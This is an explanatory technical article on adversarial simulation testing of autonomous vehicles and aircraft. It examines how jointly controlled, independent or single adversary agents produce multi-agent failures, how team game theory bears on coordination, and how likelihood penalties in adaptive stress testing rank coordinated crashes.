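# Jointly controlled adversaries in simulation testing and the realism of the multi-agent failures they find

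## How a search for failures steers several agents at once

Simulation-based failure search tests automated machines, chiefly cars and aircraft, before people's lives depend on them. Engineers connect the machine's control software to a simulated world, and an algorithm changes what happens in that world from run to run until a failure occurs, such as two cars colliding or two aircraft passing much too close. The engineers then study the cause, repair the software if it is at fault, and search again. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes such testing as common practice for self-driving cars, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists uses from aircraft collision avoidance to wind turbines and thermostats.

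The system under test is the controller whose failures the engineers are looking for. It may be a whole driving program or a single component, such as the software that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. At each small time step, the simulator gives the system a view of the scene, takes its response, and computes where everything is a moment later. A disturbance is anything in this loop that the search may set. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), disturbances can affect what the system observes, what it does, and how the world around it moves.

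*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a small example. A car is driving toward a crosswalk at 11.2 meters per second and is 35 meters away when a pedestrian starts to cross. The search controls two disturbances, the pedestrian's walk and the error in the car's sensors, but not the car's own decisions. Only the pedestrian is a disturbed actor, meaning an aircraft, vehicle, person or other agent whose behavior the search may change. The search can pick a very strange walk for the pedestrian, but each choice has a probability given by a behavior model, which is a probability model of what an actor does in a given situation. Experts write this model down or fit it to recorded data.

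### Why not just simulate ordinary traffic?

Crashes are so rare that letting simulated drivers behave as real ones do and counting the crashes takes a great deal of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) assumes that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the rate nearer one per 100 million miles. Driving that distance once doesn't establish the rate. If an accident has probability p per hour and the test lasts 1/p hours, the 2017 paper proves that the chance of seeing no accident is at least 13.5 percent. For rare events, the chance is close to 37 percent. Measuring p to within about ten percent takes something like 100/p hours, or a hundred million hours at the human rate,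 and the test has to be repeated whenever the planning code changes.

Computers can simulate many hours at once, so direct random simulation is possible, but Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call it inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. Mathematical proof, the other classical method, scales badly to large neural networks. It also needs a definition of correct behavior, which is hard to write. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that breaks a traffic rule to avoid an out-of-control truck.

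A search gets around the rarity of failures by using feedback. After each run, it measures how close the system came to failing, commonly by the smallest distance between the system under test and anything else, and favors disturbances that reduced that distance. Near misses therefore guide the search, whereas a crash count would not distinguish them from safe runs. If random simulation produces one crash in a million hours, the engineer can also estimate how often to expect such a crash, but a search that finds one in ten minutes doesn't provide that estimate.

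Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, usually with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Koren and colleagues want the most likely failure because its probability is an upper limit on that of any other failure and because it exposes a weakness that engineers can repair. They add that the simulator needs accurate models of every actor in the scene.

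### Three drivers and a middle lane

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw a car on a highway surrounded by other cars, and point out that nothing this car does can guarantee its safety. A version of that scene with illustrative numbers shows what a search can do with it.

The system under test drives a car in the middle of three lanes at 30 meters per second, 25 meters behind the driver ahead. It needs half a second to react and can then brake at 6 meters per second squared. The driver ahead, going equally fast, suddenly brakes at 8. If the following car holds its speed while it reacts, the distance it needs in order to stop in time is a simplified form of the safe-distance formula in the same paper:

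$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}} = 15 + 75 - 56.25 = 33.75 \text{ meters}$$

Here v is the speed, ρ is the reaction time, and the two b's are the braking rates of the tested car and the car ahead. The tested car has 25 meters, so it will hit the car in front at roughly 10 meters per second if it only brakes, but it can also steer.

Suppose the search controls only the driver ahead of the tested car. That driver brakes, the tested car moves into the left lane, and there is no crash. If the search also controls the driver on the left, that driver speeds up a little to fill the space, and the tested car moves right instead. The tested car has nowhere to go and crashes only when the search also controls the driver on the right and has that driver close the other gap in the same second.

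The timing matters as much as the moves do. If either neighbor closes the gap a second too late, the tested car has already left its lane. If both close it ten seconds too early, careful software could respond to the blocked lanes by dropping back. Three real drivers, each looking at a different piece of road, have no particular reason to hit that window together. For a search that steers all three it is just one more combination to try. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, put the arrangement plainly: several adversaries can be modeled as one agent, whose single action is a list with an entry for each of them. With ten possible moves per driver, that agent has a thousand combined moves at every step, and it learns which of them lead to crashes. (One agent for everything is not the only way to control several actors, and other ways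 allow less coordination.)

### Four things "realistic" can mean

Nearly everyone who works on these searches wants the failures to be realistic. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* that a badly chosen measure of risk produces scenarios that are either too trivial for the tested car or too rare to happen in the real world. These are different complaints, and "realistic" covers at least four requirements. A scenario can meet some of them without meeting the others.

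The weakest requirement is that the scenario be physically possible. Qin and colleagues give the example of a pursuit game on a grid, in which the pursuer could always win if the rules let it jump straight onto its target's square. Simulators usually meet this requirement with equations of motion. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) passes every vehicle's path through a simple model of how a car steers and accelerates, so even a very unlikely scenario consists of motions that a car could make. The middle-lane crash is physically possible, since it involves one hard stop and two small changes of speed.

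A scenario can also be plausible for each actor taken alone, meaning that a real person in that position would sometimes do the same thing. Suppose the behavior model gives a driver a 1 in 100,000 chance per second of braking that hard, or about once in 28 hours of driving, and gives each neighbor a 1 in 1,000 chance per second of filling the adjacent gap, or about once in 17 minutes. An engineer who watched a recording of any one of the three drivers would find nothing odd.

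The scenario is far less probable for all the actors together. If the three drivers act independently, their probabilities multiply to 1 in 100 billion per second, so a car driving permanently in this formation would meet the coincidence about once in 28 million hours. That is 28 times rarer than a fatal accident with a human driver. Almost no driver will ever see this crash, even though each of the three acts is unremarkable on its own.

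The multiplication is accurate only if the drivers act independently, though. Suppose that one hard stop in a hundred happens because a queue has formed across all three lanes. The drivers on either side brake for the same queue, and each has an even chance of dropping back into the space beside the tested car. Without any coordination, the formation then closes about once in 11,000 hours, 2,500 times as often as it would if the drivers were independent. A behavior model that treats each driver separately will miss a common cause like the queue. The three recorded paths could look exactly the same with or without a queue.

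A failure scenario can help the engineer if the system under test could have avoided the failure. Rempe and colleagues want scenarios that are hard but "not impossible to drive through safely", so after finding a crash they run another optimization that looks for a path the tested car could have taken to escape. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that if several simulated cars all try to ram the tested one, it will surely fail, and the failure will be useless for improving it.

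In the middle-lane case, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on when the check starts. Once the driver ahead brakes, no steering or braking can save a car that is 25 meters behind and shut in on both sides, so a check that starts then would throw the scenario out. If the check starts ten seconds earlier, the crash is easy to avoid, because a car that had been following at 34 meters would have stopped in time. A staged coincidence may therefore be useful even if it is improbable, because it can expose a habit that the engineer would want to change, which here is following too closely and relying on an open lane for escape.

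### What the engineer stands to lose

When a search finds a failure by steering several actors at once, an engineer must decide how much to believe it, and believing it too much or too little causes problems. Liu and Feng make this point about predicting other road users, where overestimating how often they behave dangerously makes a self-driving car too conservative, and underestimating it leads to failures that nobody expected.

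An engineer who trusts the coincidence completely might forbid the car ever to have neighbors on both sides. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dismiss this as "staying in the parking lot", since every highway with more than two lanes will produce the situation. The engineer might instead prepare for the worst the driver ahead could do. If the car in front can stop instantly, the last term of the safe-distance formula becomes zero and the safe distance grows from about 34 meters to 90. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into a gap that size, and the tested car will keep slowing down to reopen it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect such driving to confuse the people around the car and block traffic.

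The engineer who deletes the scenario as a three-car conspiracy has a different problem, because the weakness that it exposed does not need a conspiracy. A concrete barrier on the left, a truck on the right and one driver who brakes hard would do just as well, and that is a single disturbed actor. Rarity is also a weaker excuse than it looks. An event that turns up once in 28 million hours will reach a fleet of a million cars in about four weeks if each car spends an hour a day in the formation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the public will accept machines in place of human drivers only at around one fatality per billion hours, and measured against that target the coincidence is frequent. (A crash at 10 meters per second need not kill anyone, so the comparison is a loose one.)

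Running the simulator for longer with ordinary traffic does not fully settle the matter, because the simulated drivers are themselves a model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating such a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. They reason that a simulator might reproduce the real accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly, and engineers might then switch to another program that, once in a hundred million times, does something that confuses the people around it. The earlier match would not show that simulated people react to this as real people would. The argument seems strongest for the cases a failure search finds, in which several drivers respond to an unusual situation and to one another, and for which recorded traffic offers very few examples to check against.

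## What one controller can do that independent agents cannot

The search that staged the middle-lane crash controlled three drivers at once. Engineers can also give each driver its own controller, and how well the drivers then coordinate depends on whether the controllers share a goal, observations, training, or random numbers. With shared random numbers, two drivers can make an unpredictable choice and still reliably make the same one, which they couldn't do with separate random numbers.

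### From one controller to none

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts methods for training several agents' policies by whether training and execution (acting after training) are centralized. Engineers can use any of these methods in a failure search, as well as setups in which most of the actors do not try to cause a failure.

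A joint controller reads the state of the simulation and chooses the actions of all disturbed actors together, as in versions of adaptive stress testing that handle several aircraft. Amato notes that any single-agent learning method can train such a controller, though every added actor multiplies the number of possible combined actions.

Engineers can shrink that problem by pooling only the observations. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that reads the histories of all agents and then produces separate probabilities for each one. For five actors with two moves each, the algorithm produces ten probabilities, while a controller that rates every combination needs 32 values. Each actor can still use everything the group observes, but its move is sampled separately.

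In centralized training with decentralized execution, agents learn from pooled experience, then each acts on its own observations. Amato says the term has no formal definition, and he applies it to any training that uses information the agents will lack during execution, including one another's policies.

Independent learners each improve their own policy and treat the other actors as part of the environment. But learners that train in the same simulation adapt to one another, so they are not strictly independent adversaries. To make them strictly independent, an engineer would have to train them separately.

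With one attacker, the search steers a single actor while the other actors follow a behavior model. With no attacker, the simulator replays recorded traffic or samples from a model of it. Ding and colleagues' survey includes a method that samples whole encounters between vehicles, so actors can move in a correlated way without having a goal.

| Arrangement | Goal | Information while acting | Training | Randomness |
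|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint controller | Shared | Full state | One policy for all | Shared |
| Pooled observations | Shared | Everything that any actor sees | Together | Usually separate |
| Centralized training, decentralized execution | Shared | Own view | Together | Separate, unless the actors get a common random seed |
| Independent learners | Often the same reward | Own view | Side by side | Separate |
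| One attacker at a time | Only the attacker has one | Depends on the setup | Attacker only | Nothing to share |
| Actors sampled from a behavior model | None | Depends on the model | Fit to recorded data | Separate, unless the model samples the whole scene |

### Separate execution can leave coordination intact

Decentralized execution sounds like a safeguard against staged coincidences. Whether it is one depends on what the actors see.

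Suppose that every actor sees the full state s, and take any joint policy that does not use chance. For each state it gives a list of actions, one per actor:

$$\pi(s) = (\pi_1(s), \pi_2(s), \dots, \pi_n(s))$$

Suppose each actor i gets only the i-th entry of the list as its own policy. Each actor then computes its move from s without exchanging messages, and in every state the combined moves are exactly those the joint controller would have chosen. In the middle-lane scene, the left driver's rule becomes "when the car ahead of the tested car brakes, close the left gap", and the right driver has the matching rule for the right gap. Amato points out this split and calls it trivial.

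The argument covers only deterministic policies, but a search loses little by considering only these. If a joint policy chooses randomly between two plans, its average success cannot exceed that of the better plan. Amato notes that even when each agent has only a partial view, some deterministic policy is always among the best.

*More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves a related result. For any joint policy in which the agents' random choices depend on one another, there is a policy with independent choices that has the same value in every state. For a single decision, the coordinated policy's value is an average over combinations of moves, so it lies between the values of the worst and best combinations. Independent agents can play either of those combinations with certainty, and if they gradually shift their probabilities from one to the other, their average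 reward passes through every value in between. The independent policy only has to match the average reward, so its behavior may look quite different.

### What pooled observations add

Partial views do limit separate actors. Suppose the middle-lane trap works in only one second out of ten, and random sensor noise shifts that second from run to run. The driver ahead and the left driver can see when the moment arrives, but a truck blocks the right driver's view. If the drivers pool their observations, the right driver knows when to act and the trap works every time. Otherwise the right driver has to guess, and the trap works in one run out of ten. Joint training cannot help, because which second will work is not determined until the run begins.

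Without the noise, the truck would make no difference. If every run starts the same way and contains no chance, the time to act is always the same, so the right driver can learn it in training and act by the clock. A search that returns a fixed list of disturbances produces the same kind of fixed schedule. Qin and colleagues object that these lists are brittle, because in their pursuit game on a grid, the moves that trap a target from one starting position are useless from another.

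Actors can also recover some of the information they cannot observe directly. If the right driver can see the left driver's brake lights, joint training can turn a tap on the brakes into a signal, without anyone designing a communication channel.

If three drivers each see the answer to a different yes-or-no question and then choose between two moves, each driver has four possible rules, which gives 64 combinations for the three of them. A controller that sees all three answers can choose any of eight combined moves for each of the eight combined views. That gives it 8⁸ possible rules, or nearly 17 million, including the original 64. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the centralized class of policies is generally much larger and richer, except when every agent sees the full state.

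Joint policies form a larger class than independent ones, but they can be easier to search. Finding the best joint policy for agents that all see the full state takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, while for agents with partial and separate views the worst case is what Amato calls "essentially doubly exponential". Engineers therefore have a reason unrelated to realism to choose joint control.

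### The two-gate game

Shared randomness matters in a different situation, as a small game shows. Each of n adversaries picks one of two gates, A or B, and a defender guards one gate. The adversaries win only if they all pick the unguarded gate. The defender knows the adversaries' policies, including their probabilities, but not the outcomes of their random choices.

With a shared coin, the adversaries all go to A on heads and all go to B on tails, and they win half the time whatever the defender does. They cannot do better, because the chance that all pick A and the chance that all pick B add up to at most 1, and the defender can always block the more likely of the two.

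With separate coins, let adversary i pick gate A with probability pᵢ. If the defender guards B, the adversaries win with probability p₁p₂…pₙ. If the defender guards A, they win with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The defender chooses whichever is smaller. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, so

$$\min\Big(\prod_i p_i,\ \prod_i (1-p_i)\Big) \le \sqrt{\prod_i p_i(1-p_i)} \le \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n} = \frac{1}{2^n}$$

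Fair coins reach this bound exactly. Five adversaries that share one coin win 1/2 of the time, while five that each flip their own coin win 1/32 of the time.

Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, analyze a two-team version of this game, with teams of k players and a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A coordinated team breaks even, while a team of separate players can guarantee only −1 + 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is about −0.94 for five players. They also show that in any game with two moves per player, separate players can play each combination of moves at least 2¹⁻ᵏ times as often as any given coordinated plan does, or 1/16 as often for five players, so no such game is harsher than this one in that respect.

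Independent adversaries do far worse than that if each one only copies its own share of the joint plan, because this does not reproduce how often they act together. Suppose the plan sends all five adversaries to gate B once in a hundred runs and to gate A otherwise. If each adversary independently goes to B one time in a hundred, all five meet there once in ten billion runs. Schulman and Vazirani's construction raises each adversary's chance of choosing B to about 23 percent, so all five meet there about once in 1,600 runs.

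### Only a defender that adapts can exploit separate coins

The gap between 1/2 and 1/32 in the two-gate game depends on the defender knowing the adversaries' policies and choosing its guard in response. If the defender instead guards gate A three nights out of four no matter what the adversaries do, they can all go to B every night and win three quarters of the time. Separate policies then do as well as a joint one. A shared coin would make the adversaries win less often, since it would send them to the guarded gate more often.

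A system under test is normally this kind of defender. The car in the middle lane brakes and swerves in response to what it sees, but its software stays the same throughout the search, so its reactions are part of the adversaries' environment. Against fixed software, adversaries that see the full state lose nothing by having separate policies or separate sources of randomness. A report that the adversaries "act independently" is therefore no evidence against a staged coincidence. It is more useful to ask what each adversary sees and whether they learned together.

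If engineers repair the software between tests and run the search again, the adversaries respond to the new version and still need no coin. Whether they need one depends on the order of moves, and Schulman and Vazirani describe their gap as the benefit of committing last.

The order reverses when engineers keep the adversaries and change the software. Qin and colleagues train adversaries for this kind of reuse. In their grid game, a pursuer trained against a target moving two cells per step caught that target from 68 percent of the starting positions. It caught faster targets, moving three or four cells per step, from 72.5 percent, but nobody had designed those targets to beat it. Developers who train a new driving policy against a fixed set of adversaries are in the defender's position. Adversaries with no randomness are then easy to learn and avoid, and several adversaries that randomize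 separately are weaker than several that share a source of randomness.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Game theorists studied this situation long before anyone used it to test software. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, considered a team whose members all receive the same payoff and face one opponent. The members can agree on their strategies beforehand but cannot communicate or share a coin during play. They choose the separate strategies that make their worst-case payoff as high as possible:

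$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_n}\ \min_{y}\ u(x_1, \dots, x_n, y)$$

Here xᵢ is member i's strategy, y is the opponent's strategy, and u is the team's payoff. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, restates their theorem that such a set of strategies always exists in a finite game and always forms part of an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives the team more. In the two-gate game, everyone, including the defender, flips a fair coin, and the team's value is 1/2ⁿ. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that if the members can communicate enough, the team in effect becomes a single player, which raises the value here to 1/2.

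How much a team loses without correlation varies widely from game to game. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) defines the price of uncorrelation as a correlated team's payoff divided by an uncorrelated team's. It proves that for k teammates with m moves each, this ratio can reach mᵏ⁻¹ but never exceeds it. Five teammates with three moves each can therefore earn up to 81 times as much by correlating their moves. In randomly generated games, the measured ratio was close to 1 even with four teammates, and with two it settled at about 1.15 as the number of moves grew.

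Random games may be a poor guide to staged crashes. In a table of random payoffs, one player's wrong move usually loses the team only part of its score, while in the middle-lane trap one late driver ruins the whole attempt. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) shows how much this difference matters. In its game, a team sends traffic through a road network while opponents choose roads to make slower or more expensive. The team pays for each road once, however many members use it, so traveling together saves money. With five members and ten parallel roads, losing shared randomness multiplies the team's cost by about 4. In Basilico and colleagues' game on the same ten roads, where the opponent can stop the team altogether, the factor is 10,000. By this reasoning, coordination helps most in failures that need every driver in place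 at once, which are also the failures that look most like conspiracies.

A simulated run lasts many steps, so a team has more than one chance to coordinate. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) distinguishes teams that can communicate throughout the game from teams that can communicate only before it starts. The first kind resembles adversaries that pool their observations, and the second resembles adversaries that trained together and start the run with the same list of random numbers. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) finds that in games with several steps, the worst-case loss from weaker forms of correlation can grow without limit as the game gets larger.

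### The case for a joint controller

A joint controller can choose any combination of moves that separate actors could make, whether by plan, by accident or because of a common cause, so the engineer does not need to know why the actors would make them. If the tested car withstands every such combination, it also withstands independent adversaries, single attackers and ordinary traffic, as long as each actor obeys the same physical limits.

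This reasoning has a precedent in distributed computing, where several computers keep copies of the same service so that it survives if some of them fail. In the Byzantine fault model, a faulty computer may do anything, not just stop. In a 1999 paper, Castro and Liskov made protection against such faults fast enough for practical use. They assumed a single strong adversary that coordinates all the faulty computers and can delay messages to do the most damage.

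The adversary in this precedent cannot delay working computers forever or break the cryptography, and the guarantee holds only while fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. These limits let designers build a system that passes the test. In traffic, an unlimited joint controller can always make the car fail, so the test is open to Wachi's objection that such failures are useless for improving the car.

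*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper, quotes their assumption that the computers also fail independently of one another. Their model thus leaves the number of faulty computers to chance but assumes that the faulty ones behave in the worst possible way. A traffic engineer could similarly allow full coordination among drivers but limit how many take part. The limit would have to come from the behavior model's estimates of how often several drivers misbehave together.

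The faults may not be coordinated in practice. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), another blog post on the same paper, complains that the paper appeals to malicious attacks without a citation and that many later papers repeated the appeal. The assumption of coordination needs less defense when people attack on purpose. Orzech and Rinard have in mind fare evaders and attackers of guarded sites, who can plan together, whereas three commuters on a highway have no shared plan.

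### The case for independent adversaries

Real drivers have not trained together. If adversaries that observe and train separately still cause a crash, collusion is not needed to explain it. Basilico and colleagues' results on random games suggest that such adversaries may often miss few of the failures that a single controller would find.

Separate optimization can get stuck. If two adversaries are both at gate A while the defender guards it, neither gains by moving to gate B alone, because the pair also loses when split between gates. Both stay and never win, although they would win a quarter of the time if each chose a gate by flipping a fair coin. Basilico and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that a group that does not choose its strategies as a team can do infinitely worse than one that does. When independent adversaries fail to cause a crash, the reason may be this kind of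 stalemate rather than a safe car.

Independent control also assumes that road users act independently, which is sometimes false. A queue across three lanes gives every driver a common signal to brake, but independent adversaries with separate views may never all brake in the same second.

Independently controlled adversaries still differ from ordinary drivers because they share the goal of making the tested car fail, while real drivers mostly want to reach their destinations. According to *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players*, the standard solutions for team games do not work when the members have different goals. An engineer who also removes the shared goal is sampling from a behavior model, where failures are as rare as they are on the road.

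### The case for a single deviator

If only one actor departs from normal behavior, a failure requires one improbable act instead of several, and the engineer knows at once whose behavior to examine. One adversary can also be enough to cause frequent collisions. Qin and colleagues' formulation allows any number of adversaries, but each of their two highway studies used one. In the first, a car ahead of the tested car chose among three accelerations, had to keep within speed limits, and caused a collision in about 55 percent of episodes. In the second, a car that had to merge from in front of the tested car caused a collision in 71 to 76 percent of episodes, depending on how long it trained. An engineer might reasonably want to fix those failures before looking for any that need three cars.

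Game theory has a similar habit, since an ordinary equilibrium has to withstand only one player's change of strategy at a time. (Some traffic simulations use a looser version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared random signal and none of them gains by deciding in advance to ignore it.)

Iimura, following von Stengel and Koller, notes a weakness in this standard, which is that the opponent's equilibrium strategy is vulnerable when several team members deviate together. Suppose five adversaries and the defender in the two-gate game all flip fair coins. If one adversary instead always picks gate A, the team still wins 1/32 of the time, so a test that changes one adversary at a time finds nothing wrong with the defense. If all five always pick A, the team wins half the time, 16 times as often.

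Single-deviator tests also depend on how the other actors behave. If the other cars replay recorded paths, they cannot brake for the driver who deviates, and the test misses the pileup that one hard stop would start. If they follow a behavior model that reacts, one deviation can involve several vehicles without any coordination.

An engineer can search with one attacker, then two, then three, and record the smallest number that produces the failure, instead of fixing the number in advance. With ten vehicles nearby there are 10 single attackers, 45 pairs and 120 triples to try, which is manageable if each search takes little compute. The middle-lane crash would turn up only among the triples if the other cars drove normally.

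## How likelihood penalties treat coordinated failures

Limiting how many actors may attack is a crude way to keep contrived coincidences out of a failure search. Adaptive stress testing instead lets the search control every actor in the scene and adds a likelihood penalty to its reward, which lowers the score of disturbances that are improbable under the behavior model. Summed over a run, the penalties reflect the path likelihood, which is the probability or density that the behavior model gives to the whole sequence of disturbances. Whether this discourages a coordinated three-car attack depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a crash, and on how the behavior model combines several actors.

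### A crash first, a likely crash second

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the goal as a maximization with a constraint:

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, x_t lists everything the search sets at that step for all disturbed actors, p is the behavior model, and E is the set of failure states. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a score rather than a constraint, so the search earns this reward:

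$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most likely failing run.

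A run that crashes scores higher than a run that misses by a distance d if the crash is less than R_E + d log units more improbable, where R_E is the bonus for a failure. (One log unit is a factor of about 2.7, and 25 log units are a factor of about 70 billion.) The bonus therefore sets how much likelihood the search gives up to reach a failure. Lee and colleagues want it large enough that the search always looks for a failure first and only then improves the likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino describe the result as a softened version of the original problem, since a penalty replaces the constraint.

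The penalty for failing to find a collision can far outweigh the penalty for unlikely behavior. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The search lost 100,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 10,000 for each meter between the car and the pedestrian. At each step, it also lost points equal to the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a combined move and the expected one, accounting for correlations. Runs lasted at most 50 steps, so if the pedestrian was 100 standard deviations from normal at every step, the search would lose 5,000 points, a twentieth of the fixed penalty for a run without a collision.

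With probabilities like these, the penalty ranks failures but cannot rule any out. The middle-lane crash, at 1 in 100 billion, receives a penalty of about 25 log units. A search will drop it if it finds a likelier crash. Otherwise, it will correctly return the coordinated crash as the "most likely failure".

The likelihood penalty also doesn't cover the starting arrangement. Lipkis and Agogino's formula for the likelihood of a whole run includes a factor for the initial state, but the search starts from a fixed state, so that factor is constant and doesn't affect the result. In the middle-lane scene, the penalty applies to the three drivers' moves but not to the tested car starting out boxed in.

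A smaller penalty for missing does let likelihood push back. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The search added errors to the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was, while that vehicle cut in ahead. When a run without a collision cost 10,000 points plus a distance term, 96 percent of training runs ended in a collision, with an average log-probability of −5,360. When it cost 500 points, 45 percent did, and the average rose to −2,465. (The values in between do not line up neatly: 5,000 points produced fewer collisions than 1,000.)

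Settings unrelated to realism mattered about as much. Giving the learning algorithm a larger memory of past runs raised the log-probability from −5,360 to −3,182 and left the collision rate at 98 percent. The likelihood of the path a search finds therefore depends partly on how well the search was tuned, and "most likely failure" in a report of such a test is best read as the most likely failure the search found.

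### Setting the disturbances or drawing them

A search with a likelihood penalty can set disturbances directly or choose random seeds, which are numbers that fix what the simulator's random number generator produces. Lee and colleagues needed the second method because their collision avoidance software came as a compiled file whose internal state they could not read. At each step, the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw every agent's disturbances from the behavior model and returns the likelihood of that draw. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the run exactly.

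One seed sets every actor's moves, so this is still joint control. But the search now samples only moves that ordinary traffic could produce, in proportion to how often it would produce them. In Lee and colleagues' two-aircraft tests, a search had 2,000 runs of at most 50 one-second steps, or at most 100,000 draws. If a search of that size starts from the middle-lane formation, the chance that any of its draws contains all three drivers' moves in the same second is about one in a million. A search that sets the disturbances directly can try that combination at any time.

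Searching over random seeds guards against unlikely behavior at each step, but much less against an unlikely sequence of steps. If the search keeps the most harmful of 20 draws at each of ten steps, none of the ten choices is unusual on its own, but the chance that ordinary traffic would make all ten in a row is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The search can therefore produce an unlikely coordinated failure that builds up over several seconds, such as one in which one neighbor creeps forward in the first second and the other in the fourth.

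Seeds also make the search harder. Neighboring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a small change to a near miss by changing its seeds slightly. Lee and colleagues use a tree search, which returns to promising sequences of seeds and tries new continuations from there.

### Nine mild deviations or one wild one

When the behavior model treats n actors as independent, their log-likelihoods add:

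$$\log p(x_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(x_t^i \mid s_t)$$

How the search spreads a failure over the actors then depends on the tails of p_i, meaning how fast the probability of a deviation falls as the deviation grows.

Suppose that the tested car is last in a line and crashes if the slowdowns of the nine drivers ahead add up to 12 units, where one unit is the usual spread of one driver's behavior. One driver could supply all 12, or each could supply 1.33. The cost of a choice is the number of log units by which it falls below the most likely behavior, in which nobody deviates. Under a Gaussian model, the familiar bell curve, a deviation of x costs x²/2. One driver alone pays 144/2 = 72. Nine drivers sharing equally pay 9 × (1.33²/2) = 8, and in general n drivers sharing a total of D pay

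$$n \cdot \frac{(D/n)^2}{2} = \frac{D^2}{2n}$$

so each added participant makes the failure cheaper.

The Cauchy distribution also has a single peak, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The penalty for a deviation of x is log(1 + x²). If one driver deviates by all 12 units, the penalty is log 145, or about 5.0. If nine drivers share the deviation equally, the total penalty is 9 × log(1 + 1.33²), or about 9.2, so the single driver now has the lower penalty. The lowest possible penalty is about 4.9, when one driver deviates by 11.3 units and the others by about 0.09 each.

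| Behavior model | One driver deviates by 12 | Nine drivers deviate by 1.33 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent drivers | 72 | 8 |
| Laplace, independent drivers | 12 | 12 |
| Cauchy, independent drivers | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Cauchy, one spread shared by all drivers | 24.9 | 14.2 |

Under a Laplace distribution, probability falls by the same factor with each added unit, so every split of the 12 units among the agents has the same penalty. This distribution is the boundary between those that favor spreading the units across agents and those that favor concentrating them in one.

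This is the subject of large-deviation theory, which studies how the chances of extreme outcomes shrink and what those outcomes look like when they happen. When many independent quantities with thin tails add up to an extreme total, each has usually shifted a little in the same direction, whereas with heavy tails, one has usually made a huge jump and the rest have behaved normally. The nine drivers follow this pattern. Under the Gaussian model, their total reaches 12 about once in 32,000 moments, while the chance that any one driver deviates by 12 is smaller than 1 in 10³¹. Under the Cauchy model, the total reaches 12 in 20 percent of moments, and at least one driver reaches 12 alone in 21 percent. For a total of 1,200, both probabilities are about 0.24 percent.

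An engineer who picks a Gaussian for convenience may not notice that it makes the search favor a group of slightly odd drivers over one reckless one. Warner and colleagues use Gaussian noise, and Koren and Kochenderfer measure distance in standard deviations, which also suits a Gaussian. However, Koren and Kochenderfer's reward adds up the distances without squaring them. Their scene had a single pedestrian, but if the same formula were applied to the nine drivers, the penalty would be 4 if they all deviate in the same second and 12 if they deviate in nine different seconds. The Gaussian log-likelihood penalty is 8 in both cases. The unsquared version therefore penalizes deviations less when they are simultaneous, which is the feature that makes a failure look staged.

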